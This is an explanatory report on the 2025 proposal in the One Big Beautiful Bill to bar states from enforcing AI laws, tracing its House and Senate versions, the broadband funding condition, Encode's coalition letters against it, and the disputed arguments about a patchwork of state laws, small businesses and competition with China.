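# Encode and the coalition against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

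## What the moratorium would have done

The proposed federal moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. House Republicans added it to the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package, in May 2025, and the House passed the bill on 22 May with a ten-year moratorium. Senators rewrote the provision repeatedly in June, tying it to federal broadband money and eventually cutting the term to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the package became law without it. Encode, an advocacy group, helped organise the opposition.

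Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject. Congress generally uses it to replace differing state rules with a federal one. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article on the proposal in the newsletter Obsolete, gives the examples of trucking in 1994 and food labels in 1990. The moratorium would have overridden state AI laws without replacing them with a federal rule.

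The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority because it cannot be filibustered. Republicans held 53 seats, so an ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to end a filibuster. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they have no real budgetary effect, or if their budgetary effect is merely incidental to their policy aim. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator may object to a provision under the rule, and that the presiding officer then decides on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Sixty senators can waive the objection. The vice president can overrule the parliamentarian's advice, but nobody had done that in 50 years. A ban on enforcing state laws does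 not by itself involve any spending, which explains most of what happened to the text in June.

Senators tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in late 2021 to extend internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, makes the grants to 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). In federal grants, to "obligate" money is to commit it legally to a recipient, and to "deobligate" it is to withdraw that commitment. By June 2025 NTIA had obligated the $42.45 billion but released little of it, because states still needed approval for their final plans.

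### From a "learning period" to a House bill

The idea appears to go back to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 post for the free-market R Street Institute. He cited two precedents. One was a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial spaceflight. The other, more relevant one was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. That freeze initially ran for three years, as an opinion article in The Washington Times (2024) noted in arguing for AI preemption, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

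Thierer's version was in some ways more modest than what followed. It would have restrained new federal mandates as well as state ones, and he thought any preemption would need exceptions for areas of traditional state authority such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The tax freeze had also been narrower, covering only one kind of law.

Over the next year the idea gained support, though rarely in the form Congress eventually considered. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI floated preemption paired with a strong federal standard. One of its chairs, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". In comments on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws in some way. It is less clear who got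 the idea into the budget bill. A political consultant told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by technology companies, while a lobbyist credited Andreessen Horowitz in particular. Both were working against the provision or advising people who were, and neither gave a name.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first text of the moratorium on 11 May 2025. The ban was in a section of the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) print that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. An attempt to remove the ban in committee failed, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. Later that month, in a statement to one of the committee's panels (*Adam Thierer Testimony*), Thierer presented the provision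 as the kind of moratorium he had been recommending.

Four main versions followed.

| Text | Term | States it bound | What a state risked by enforcing its AI laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House, 22 May | 10 years | All | No money, but the laws had no force |
| Senate, 5 June | 10 years | All, on its wording | New BEAD money and its existing BEAD grant |
| Senate, 27 June | 10 years | Those that took new BEAD money | The new money and its existing BEAD grant |
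| Blackburn–Cruz, 29 June | 5 years | Those that took new BEAD money | The new money and its existing BEAD grant |

### The House text

The U.S. House of Representatives passed its version of *HR 1* by 215 votes to 214. Section 43201 would have barred every state and locality from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". States could still have passed such laws, but they could not have enforced new or existing ones.

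The definitions were broad enough to cover a credit-scoring formula built from ordinary statistics. An automated decision system was any process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

A state law could have avoided the moratorium in two ways. One was a late addition that would have let states go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that this would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

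The other exemption had three conditions. The law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be to clear the way for AI, by removing legal obstacles or streamlining procedures such as permits. It could not impose any substantive requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law (one that covers all conduct of a kind, such as fraud, and does not single out AI) imposed it in the same manner on comparable technology. And any fee had to be reasonable and cost-based. The conditions were joined by "and", so read literally, a law had to meet all three. An ordinary consumer protection statute would fail the first, because its purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the allowance for generally applicable laws would then cover almost nothing. Obernolte told a hearing that states would stay free to use laws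 that did not target AI specifically, but the text did not include that assurance.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) is a good test case. The state passed it in March 2024 to update its right-of-publicity law, which governs the commercial use of a person's identity. PYMNTS describes it as the first state law to protect performers against AI impersonation. The Institute for Law and AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out that the Act forbids reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means, although legislators obviously had AI in mind.

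Under the House text, Tennessee could have argued that the Act did not regulate AI, or that it was generally applicable and treated a cloned voice like any other copy. But the Act was not meant to help AI spread, and the exemption for criminal penalties would have protected it only to the extent that violating it was a crime. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did not want to take that risk. She said at a hearing on deepfakes in May that until Congress had passed protections of its own, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things".

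### The Senate text of 5 June

Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision to satisfy the Byrd rule. His text added $500 million to BEAD, allowed BEAD grants to pay for AI infrastructure as well as broadband, and withheld the program's money from any state that did not comply with the moratorium. Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025) interpreted this as the committee replacing the ban with a funding condition.

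As worded, the ban seems to have covered even states that refused the broadband money. The Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduced the text in full. Subsection (p) contained the funding condition, but subsection (q) still barred any "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state or territory, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, regardless of whether it had accepted any money. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, concluded that the ban would bind every state automatically.

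More than $500 million was also at risk, because a change to subsection (g) would have let NTIA deobligate grants already awarded to any state "not in compliance with subsection (q)". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported the next day that the Commerce Department could use this power to claw back money from the original fund.

Cruz's exemptions differed slightly from the House's. To be exempt, a generally applicable law no longer had to treat AI the same way as comparable technology, and the text gave "a body of common law", or rules that judges develop case by case, as an example of such a law. Cruz's version dropped the exemption for criminal penalties but kept the "and". So the ELVIS Act was no safer than before, any criminal provisions in it had lost their protection, and Tennessee's broadband grant now depended on whether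 the act was exempt.

### The June revision and the $42.45 billion

The parliamentarian decided on 21 June that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, CFO Dive reported. The decision surprised even Senate veterans. On 25 June Cruz's committee published updated wording, which renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and limited it to states to which NTIA obligated money "made available under this section" after the bill became law. Cruz called the arrangement voluntary, since only states that wanted some of the $500 million would have to pause their AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the original fund was at stake too. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called the dispute "a $40 billion disagreement".

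Part of the disagreement was about the words "this section", which referred to the section of federal law that sets up BEAD as a whole. A condition on money "made available under this section" could therefore reach the old fund along with the new, as the Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). The draft also extended the condition to the "expenditures" of states and of "any other subgrantee", which covers the companies and local bodies that states pay to build networks. States had not yet passed their BEAD money on to subgrantees, and doing so might have triggered the condition even in a state that had turned down the new money.

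Bullock and Arnold (2025) read the funding condition more narrowly in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. They thought the condition covered only money that became available after enactment. They saw the danger in the deobligation clause, which applied to "grant funds" without limiting their source or date. A state that accepted even a small part of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, perhaps unintentionally, could lose its whole BEAD grant.

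They thought a state that refused the new money might also become subject to the moratorium. NTIA could withdraw the state's old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, and any money it then recommitted would come with the moratorium attached. An analysis from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee described a similar sequence for Utah, which had $317 million at stake. It is unclear whether NTIA would have gone that far. But Howard Lutnick, who oversaw the agency as commerce secretary, had posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", and an optional $500 million program could do that only if every state felt obliged to join.

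On 26 June the parliamentarian reopened her decision and advised Cruz to rewrite the provision. A narrower draft came out on 27 June, and News From The States reported that she ruled the same day that it could stay. According to Obsolete, the new draft made clear that a state risked its share of the original fund only if it took some of the new money. The Center for American Progress agreed that the rewrite fixed nearly every problem it had raised, though it still had doubts about one phrase in the appropriation. Cantwell was not persuaded, and the two senators were still arguing on 30 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

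The risk to a state that accepted the new money had not shrunk. The old BEAD fund was about 85 times the size of the new one, so if NTIA had divided both in the same proportions, a state would have risked roughly $85 of existing money for each new dollar. The pressure to comply would also have varied between states. Montana and New York were due similar BEAD grants, but Montana's equalled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. The law professor Gabriel Weil observed that in many states a governor could have accepted the money alone and bound successors for years.

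States that violated the moratorium would probably have risked lawsuits as well as the loss of federal money. The ban in subsection (q) was a flat prohibition that did not leave enforcement to the Commerce Department, and courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. An AI company could therefore have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or pleaded the moratorium as a defence when a state sued it. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, considered this right to sue a second procedural defect. To satisfy the Byrd rule, the ban had to be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending, and a right for outsiders to sue is hard to describe as a condition of a federal grant to a state. The parliamentarian seems not to have ruled on the point.

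Tennessee could now either decline the new money and keep enforcing the ELVIS Act, or take the money and hope that the Act counted as generally applicable.

### The Blackburn–Cruz text

Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise on Sunday 29 June. It cut the term to five years and rewrote the exemption for generally applicable laws to cover those Blackburn cared about. According to the wording in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, the exemption now expressly included laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, "rights of publicity" and the "protection of a person's name, image, voice, or likeness". The last two items describe the ELVIS Act almost exactly. Blackburn said Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

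However, these laws were exempt only if they achieved their purposes without placing an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium*, a further commentary published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to protect would most likely not be protected. They argued that the Act's targets are almost entirely AI systems and their outputs, and that AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects. A burden that falls almost wholly on AI is disproportionate in the plain sense of the word, even if the law is reasonable.

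To avoid this problem, Tennessee could have argued that the qualification applied only to the last item on the list, the common law. Arnold and Bullock doubted this reading for two reasons. A comma separated the qualification from the list, which suggests that it applied to every item. And the common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately, so there would have been little reason to qualify it alone.

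Supporters saw the clause as much less threatening. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the compromise simply named some kinds of generally applicable law that would be exempt. This reading is plausible, because a judge might well hesitate to read a qualification in a way that cancelled the examples Congress had just listed, and Arnold and Bullock allowed that other readings were possible. The Institute for Law and AI also stressed in a later analysis that the prohibition covers any technology, which makes the Act look less like a law aimed only at AI. Even so, the new clause gave companies an argument that the earlier drafts had not. Arnold and Bullock thought it might also remove the exemption for some laws, such as those on facial recognition and data protection.

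Only litigation could have settled the matter. A voice-cloning company that Tennessee sued under the ELVIS Act could have argued that the Act burdened AI disproportionately, and different courts might have reached different conclusions. If the state had taken any of the new money and then lost such a case, NTIA could have withdrawn Tennessee's entire broadband grant.

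## How Encode and its allies organised the opposition

Encode led three letters to Congress against the moratorium with other groups, and helped organise a fourth, all between 21 May and 30 June 2025. Even in 2026, Encode listed only ten staff on its website. Sneha Revanur launched it in July 2020, according to *Sneha Revanur*, a biography on the group's old site. She was 15, and the group, then called Encode Justice, was a network of student volunteers.

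### From student volunteers to coalitions

Revanur's first campaign was against Proposition 25, a 2020 ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing each defendant. The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'* reported in 2021 that critics considered the system racially biased. Voters rejected the measure. Revanur noticed how few young people took part in the campaign, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. Her own group eventually had 600 students from 40 countries.

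Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Revanur on 26 and 28 May 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Revanur said that in 2020 she thought the main danger was that courts and other institutions would defer to software that was not good enough. Friends tried and failed to talk her out of this view. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college, and now worries more that society is unprepared for how capable AI will become.

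She also lost confidence in the volunteer network. It could get a lot of people to call their member of Congress, but she found it hard to turn the work of unpaid high school and college students into political results. She was also uncomfortable claiming to speak for the public, since people's views on AI varied so much and were often half-formed. So Encode began bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy and letting them speak for themselves. She cited child-safety groups and mothers who had lost children to "addictive AI companions". She considers this kind of politics more honest and more effective.

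Revanur did not say when the change happened, but Encode was already working this way in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support the bill, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Opposing the moratorium was easier in one respect because, as Revanur pointed out, people with very different goals unite against a common enemy much more readily than they agree on something to support.

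Encode's money comes partly from funders who share her concern about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, recommended a $250,000 grant for general support, according to its *Encode* (2025). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $516,000, from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Encode also names the Archewell and Heising-Simons foundations among its supporters, and says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

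The letters Encode led in 2025 dealt with deepfake pornography, AI companions and social media algorithms, and did not mention loss of control over AI or any other catastrophe. Whistleblower protection, which appeared in a list of the kinds of state law at risk, was probably the closest they came to Encode's own agenda, since the group was then sponsoring a California bill to protect employees of AI companies who report dangers.

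### The first two letters

The first letter went to congressional leaders on 21 May, the day before the House passed the bill. Common Sense Media (2025), which rates films, apps and other media for parents, announced it with the names of 77 organisations. The group led the effort jointly with Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. It is hard to tell which of the four recruited which signatories, but Common Sense Media and Fairplay were established child-safety organisations and presumably already had many of the contacts.

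Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, spoke for the organisation throughout. He argued that technology companies had learned they could stall legislation in Congress and now wanted to take away the states' power to act. Encode used the same statement word for word when it announced the June letter.

On 3 June, two days before Cruz published his version, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent a letter of their own. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's House of Representatives, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader of South Dakota's Senate. The signatories were a small fraction of the country's more than 7,000 state legislators, but they included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. The even split was almost certainly deliberate.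 Guffey was a useful messenger to Republicans in Washington because President Trump had praised him the month before for supporting the Take It Down Act, a federal law against deepfake pornography.

Five groups organised this letter behind the scenes. One of them, the Transparency Coalition, named the others in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* as Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy. In its statement, Encode applauded the letter and credited Guffey and Larson, but did not mention its own role. Revanur later described this approach, which made political sense because a senator can dismiss an advocacy group more easily than a legislator from the senator's own party and state.

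### The letter of 27 June

Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance sent a second letter on 27 June with 141 names, nearly twice as many as the May letter. Senator Blackburn shared it the next day, according to an Encode press release (2025). She wrote that "countless organizations" opposed the effort to block state laws and that senators should stand with them.

At least two entries on the list of signatories are descriptions rather than organisations, such as "Social Psychologist and Author", and seem to have been typed into the wrong box. Dozens of the groups campaign against human trafficking or sexual exploitation. Several are foundations named after children who died, including the Alexander Neville Foundation and David's Legacy Foundation. Link Oregon, which runs a fibre network, and the National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which works on internet access,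 would have had less reason to sign before Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband money.

Most of these signatories had a single cause, usually the protection of children, that has supporters in both parties. A minority were recognisably progressive, including the American Federation of Teachers, the NAACP, the consumer group Public Citizen and the trial lawyers' association. A small minority, perhaps one in ten, were recognisably conservative. These included the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council, two Christian conservative groups that lobby in their states; the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage; and the Center for Family and Human Rights, which opposes abortion at the United Nations.

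Revanur said in 2026 that not all these groups would have found one another "without some degree of active coordination". This seems most plausible for the conservative and anti-trafficking groups, because progressive groups were already well organised against the moratorium without Encode's help.

She attributed much of the coordination to Billen, who by 2026 was running monthly calls with hundreds of allies. It is unclear when the calls began, but they probably mattered more in the later disputes over preemption, because the fight over the budget bill lasted only seven weeks.

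The alliance had limits, which Encode tried to manage. When a partner asks for support on a child-safety bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks the text for conflicts with free speech, and Encode sometimes declines. Revanur thinks personal trust is the main thing holding such a coalition together. Allies who know the staff will ask about bill text they dislike, listen to the explanation, and often change their minds.

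### The letter against the compromise

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn, who had circulated the coalition's letter the day before, agreed with Cruz on a compromise version of the moratorium that she said would protect children and artists. By Monday, Encode and its allies had a new letter to the Senate with more than 130 names. ARI had replaced Fairplay among the four lead signatories.

The letter focused on the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause. Like Arnold and Bullock the evening before, its signatories argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test. This argument responded directly to Blackburn, and the signatories included four music groups that had not signed on 27 June: the Music Artists Coalition, the Music Workers Alliance, the Society of Composers & Lyricists and the Future of Music Coalition. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that groups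 attacked the clause as a loophole that would strip Tennessee of its protections. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal.

Some other new signatories came from different parts of the opposition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who had worked at Google for five years, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, signed as individuals. The Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders, also signed, as did Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group that had been running its own campaign.

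### What others organised

Demand Progress had written to the House on 19 May, two days before Encode's first letter. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) reported more than 140 signatory organisations, which is easy to confuse with Encode's total in June. Obsolete's report that over 140 civil society groups had joined the opposition referred to the groups Demand Progress had organised.

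Only a dozen of the signatories of Encode's 27 June letter had also signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Encode was one of them, along with Common Sense Media and the American Federation of Teachers. The signatories of the Demand Progress letter could fairly be described as left-leaning. They included the Service Employees International Union, Greenpeace USA, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the National Organization for Women, and no obviously conservative group. The letter also included a warning, absent from Encode's, that unregulated AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

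After Cruz added the broadband condition, Demand Progress sent the Senate another letter, again with more than 140 organisations. Its corporate power director said in *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* that states now had to choose between broadband and "AI lawlessness". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights organised a separate letter to senators from more than 50 civil rights groups, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium*. The groups were especially concerned about the moratorium's effect on state laws that require testing of facial recognition systems, which can lead to false arrests when they misidentify people.

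State officials may have been harder for Republican senators to ignore. In May, forty attorneys general, from both Republican and Democratic states, wrote to Congress against the moratorium. On 26 June, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter that also objected to it, "on behalf of the nation's states, cities, counties and municipalities".

Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, then led a letter, dated 27 June, from 17 Republican governors, well over half the party's total. They addressed it only to the Republican leaders of the two chambers, John Thune and Mike Johnson, and were careful to say that they supported the bill as a whole. They objected that Congress was taking away the states' power to protect their citizens. They did not mention broadband, although several had a lot of money at stake.

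The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* lists all the governors who signed the letter. They include Greg Gianforte of Montana, Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee, the state with the ELVIS Act. Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's state, did not sign. Neither the letter nor the announcement suggests that Encode was involved.

ARI worked both with Encode and separately. According to MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, it helped organise the state lawmakers' letter and the coalition of more than 130 groups, and helped collect over 25,000 voter petitions. On Thursday 26 June it held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. This was apparently the virtual event that Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* covered, at which Fiefia called a decade "a lifetime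 in technology". ARI was less opposed to preemption in principle than some of its allies. Its president, Brad Carson, said on 3 June that there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework for AI.

Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics and on social media, signed Encode's letter of 27 June and also ran its own lobbying effort. It brought former members of Congress to meetings on Capitol Hill and mobilised more than 60,000 grassroots advocates. It is unclear how many of these advocates had also signed ARI's petition, or how many contacted a senator.

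Besides the governors, opponents on the right included the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis campaigned against the provision among Trump's supporters. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) listed the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents, alongside the Teamsters and the NAACP.

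Encode now says on its website that it "built and still run[s]" the coalition against federal preemption. That claim is too strong if the coalition includes everyone who opposed the moratorium in 2025, because the governors, the civil rights groups and Demand Progress's unions had their own organisers. It is more defensible for the child-safety coalition, though Encode shared the lead there with at least three other groups at every stage. Revanur was more modest in her interview, saying Encode had been "able to contribute to this alongside allied orgs" such as ARI.

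## The arguments for and against the moratorium

### The "patchwork" of state laws

Supporters argued most often that states were creating a "patchwork" of AI laws that companies would struggle to follow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, and many state and local chambers wrote to Senate leaders on 9 June that legislators had already introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year. They also argued that companies want to sell one product nationwide, so they tend to build it to the strictest state's rules, and customers in states that chose not to regulate get the restricted version too.

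Some supporters went further and said that the laws conflicted. Neil Bradley, a Chamber executive, wrote of "a maze of contradictory requirements", and the trade group NetChoice told senators that the burden was "impossible". A journalist for Obsolete asked supporters on social media for examples of AI laws that could not both be obeyed. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. When the journalist objected that inconsistent laws need not contradict one another, Chilson gave no example of two that did. The closest thing to a conflict was between laws in Colorado and California. Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data to show that they have not discriminated. California lets people have their data deleted, but allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to keep.

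The critics seem to have been right that the laws did not conflict, but complying could still be expensive, because a company may need a lawyer to work out which of the 57 definitions cover its product.

The figure of 1,000 bills was a poor measure of the burden. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a rebuttal for the Consumer Federation of America, used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them. Many AI bills only create task forces or allocate money, so the rebuttal also used IAPP's narrower list of bills that apply generally and only to private organisations. That list contained 56 bills, six of which had passed.

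Six is probably too low, because IAPP's list leaves out laws on a single use of AI, which companies in that line of business still have to obey. Opponents also used much larger numbers to show what the public would lose. Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably override. Both counts can be correct, but a law important enough to save usually also places some burden on those who must follow it.

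It is also unclear that states' approaches to AI law were diverging. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, analysed 1,804 state and federal bills and found that legislators often borrow and refine one another's wording (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, described states as going in "fifty different directions", but the conservative Institute for Family Studies disputed that description in *Patchwork or Consensus* in April 2026.

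### The evidence on small businesses

The Chamber's letter stated that 25 percent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. The figure comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2024), an online survey of 1,100 firms with fewer than 250 employees. But the survey asked this question only of firms that did not use AI. Forty percent of firms said they used generative AI, so the share of all small firms that were not using AI because of these concerns was probably closer to 15 percent. Even among non-users, more firms said they did not know enough about AI or could not see how it would help than cited legal or compliance concerns. A later letter from U.S. Black Chambers (2025) repeated the mistake.

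A stronger figure for the Chamber's case was that 51 percent of all the firms worried about higher compliance and litigation costs from differing state laws. The share rose to 65 percent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025), which surveyed 3,870 firms between 6 and 26 June, during the Senate fight. The Chamber published the results in August, after the vote. The worry seems to be real and growing. However, the firms were asked only whether they agreed with a prepared statement, which covered privacy and technology laws as well as AI laws, and not what they had spent. In 2024, 86 percent expected some difficulty with rules on disclosure, risk assessment and human oversight, but 68 percent thought they were very or fairly well prepared to comply.

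The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also overstated a result from the 2025 survey. Among firms that used AI, 77 percent agreed that limiting their access to it would slow their growth. In its review of the year, the Chamber cited this as "proving patchwork AI regulations would negatively impact 77%" of such firms. But a law can regulate AI without limiting a firm's access to it, for example by requiring the firm to tell customers when it uses AI.

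A good argument for the moratorium is that regulation is harder on small firms, which have no compliance department. Thierer, who had proposed the original moratorium, quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony that September. But 63 percent of the small firms using AI relied mostly or entirely on tools from other companies, so many rules for AI developers would reach them only through their suppliers. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) warned that the moratorium could itself disadvantage small and mid-sized businesses.

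### Competition with China

Cruz's committee titled its fact sheet on the provision "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race". American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, bought at least $1 million of advertisements for the moratorium. In one recent advertisement, a manufacturer said "we can't let China get the upper hand". At a House hearing on 21 May, Republicans combined this concern about China with attacks on the European Union's AI Act (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). They believed regulation had held back Europe's technology companies and that state laws would hold back America's. Thierer told them that many of the 1,000 bills took a similar "top-down, bureaucratic approach".

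Critics replied that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States does. That June, for example, Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams. Yet Chinese developers had reduced the American lead from a reported several years to months. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation would lose the AI race, but a weaker one to the patchwork argument, because supporters could say that Chinese companies follow one national set of rules. Supporters argued mainly from what states might do, though an example of a state law that had slowed an American developer would have helped them more.

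### Overriding state law without a federal law

The Chamber argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write the missing federal law. Richards (2025), who works on technology policy there, argued that Americans would have plenty of protection in the meantime. State attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies using AI, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against deceptive practices. He cited the Take It Down Act as proof that Congress could legislate when needed.

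Opponents thought Congress's record gave little reason to expect a federal AI law. In *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 260 state legislators cited "the long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, had made the same point in 2024, when Congress still had not passed a national data privacy law six years after California passed its own. He accused companies of asking for federal rules while making them impossible to pass. A moratorium might also have reduced the pressure on Congress, since companies with no state rules to escape would have had less reason to want federal ones.

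This objection had support on the right. The Heritage Foundation complained that there were "no federal safeguards to replace" the state laws, according to *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list compiled by the moratorium's opponents on the Senate Commerce Committee.

Several AI companies had also asked for something different from the moratorium in their comments on the White House's AI strategy. OpenAI wanted a national framework that was "purely voluntary", and Google wanted a unified one for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Meta asked Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, suggested a moratorium, but only on state laws about developing frontier models, and only until national standards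 were in place. Amazon complained of a patchwork of laws without explicitly requesting preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention the subject. Once the provision was moving through Congress, the Financial Times reported that a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June, calling its motives "understandable" but a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he argued that without a federal plan the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with no action by states and no national policy. He proposed a federal law requiring AI developers to disclose how they test their models for dangers and what they do about the results. States could pass similar laws in the meantime, and he accepted that the federal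 standard could then supersede them.

*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, replied that an established company was asking for rules that would burden its rivals. This objection has some merit, because Anthropic already published test results voluntarily and Amodei's law might have burdened it less than others. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and the article does not explain why Congress should remove state rules before it has agreed on federal ones.

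### Deepfakes, companions and scams

Encode and its allies talked mostly about harms that had already happened. Their letter of 27 June said that 15 percent of high school students, "representing millions of kids", reported knowing a classmate who was a victim of AI-generated sexual images.

The figure comes from *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024) by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. In an online survey in the summer of 2024, CDT asked 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 whether they had heard of deepfakes of "someone associated with their school" in the last school year. Fifteen percent had heard of one that was sexually explicit or intimate. CDT did not ask students whether they knew a victim, and the person depicted could have been a teacher or a parent.

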